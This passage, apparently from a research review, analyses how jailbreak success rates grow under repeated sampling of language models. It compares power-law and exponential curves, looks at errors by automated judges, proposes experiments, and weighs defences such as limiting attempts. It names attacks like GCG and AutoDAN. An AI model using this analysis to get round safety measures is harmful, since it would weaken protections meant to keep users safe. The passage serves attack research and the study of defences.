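The curve bends even if the full population of requests follows a power law. If p is spread evenly, the hardest of 400 requests would typically have a p of about 1/400, so the curve would start to bend after a few hundred attempts. With 40 requests, it would bend after a few dozen. When Biroli recalculated the curve using random subsets of the 400 requests, the bend did come after more attempts as the subsets grew.

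This could also explain why Halder and colleagues saw the exponential part mainly under strong attacks. An attack that makes the hardest request easier makes the bend appear within the number of samples tested, whether or not it creates a true minimum for the population. But Biroli tested only random noise in the embeddings and random changes to characters, and says that the trap model does not cover GCG or AutoDAN. The objection does not refute Halder and colleagues' result.

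### Data that would decide

The most informative experiment would repeat the attacks of Halder and colleagues on a much larger set of requests from a single source. If an attack has at least a 2% chance per sample of succeeding on every request, the exponential factor should take effect after about 50 samples, however many requests the set contains. If the hardest request in the set determines when the factor takes effect, that should happen at larger numbers of samples as the set grows from 100 requests to 1,000 and then 10,000.

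Such a test could put an upper limit on the share of very hard requests, but it could not rule them out. If all 400 requests in a random sample had a p above 2%, then with 95% confidence no more than about 0.75% of the population would have a p below 2%. That remainder could still produce a power law. Sampling the same 400 requests more often would measure each p more precisely but would not reduce this uncertainty.

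Errors by automated judges could also create a false minimum. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would make even a perfectly safe request appear to fail at an exponential rate. In Biroli's data, the main judge flagged 4.4% of answers and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. People who checked a sample from the smaller Qwen model agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's. The curve for that model bent at about 100 attempts with the main judge but had not bent by 10,000 with the stricter one. The trap model still forecast better than the Beta distribution with the stricter judge, so judging errors alone don't explain its advantage. A decisive experiment would still need people to check the rare successes on the hardest requests, because those determine the end of the curve.

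It takes a long range of N before the bend to tell a fixed exponent from a rising one. A true power law should settle at one slope, while the slope under the trap model should keep rising. Early values can't distinguish them, because the slope of 1/(N + 1) also rises at first, from 0.67 at N = 2 to 0.99 at N = 100.

### Small probabilities and high dimensions

In these models, as in the concentration theorems for images, a seemingly small set of bad outcomes becomes hard to avoid when the attacker can make enough changes or attempts. Mahloujifar and colleagues start from a modest error rate and show that changing a limited number of positions turns almost any input into an error. Similarly, when each answer has a small chance of being unsafe, repeated sampling makes at least one unsafe answer almost certain.

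In the image theorems, the randomness is in which natural input is drawn, while in repeated sampling it is in the model's answers or the attacker's random changes. A deterministic image classifier can therefore still have an adversarial example near almost every picture, but asking a language model the same question again would not help an attacker if the model always chose its most probable next token.

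In the image theorems, the error is also close to the original input. The formulas for repeated attempts contain neither a distance nor the number of dimensions, which Fort's experiments varied. The speed of the attack depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If p is spread evenly across requests, an attacker would need about seven million attempts per request to shrink the unbroken share to the share that the bound by Shafahi and colleagues left safe in the example with 3,072 dimensions.

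The two kinds of theory also suggest different defences. If dimension is the cause, the attacker's advantage comes from the space of inputs, and a developer can do little except restrict those inputs. If repeated sampling is the cause, limiting the number of attempts helps, and so does lowering p on the requests that are easiest to break. These measures would not stop an attacker who uses a gradient to find a prompt with a high p and then needs only one attempt. The probability models take p as given, so they cannot explain why such prompts exist.
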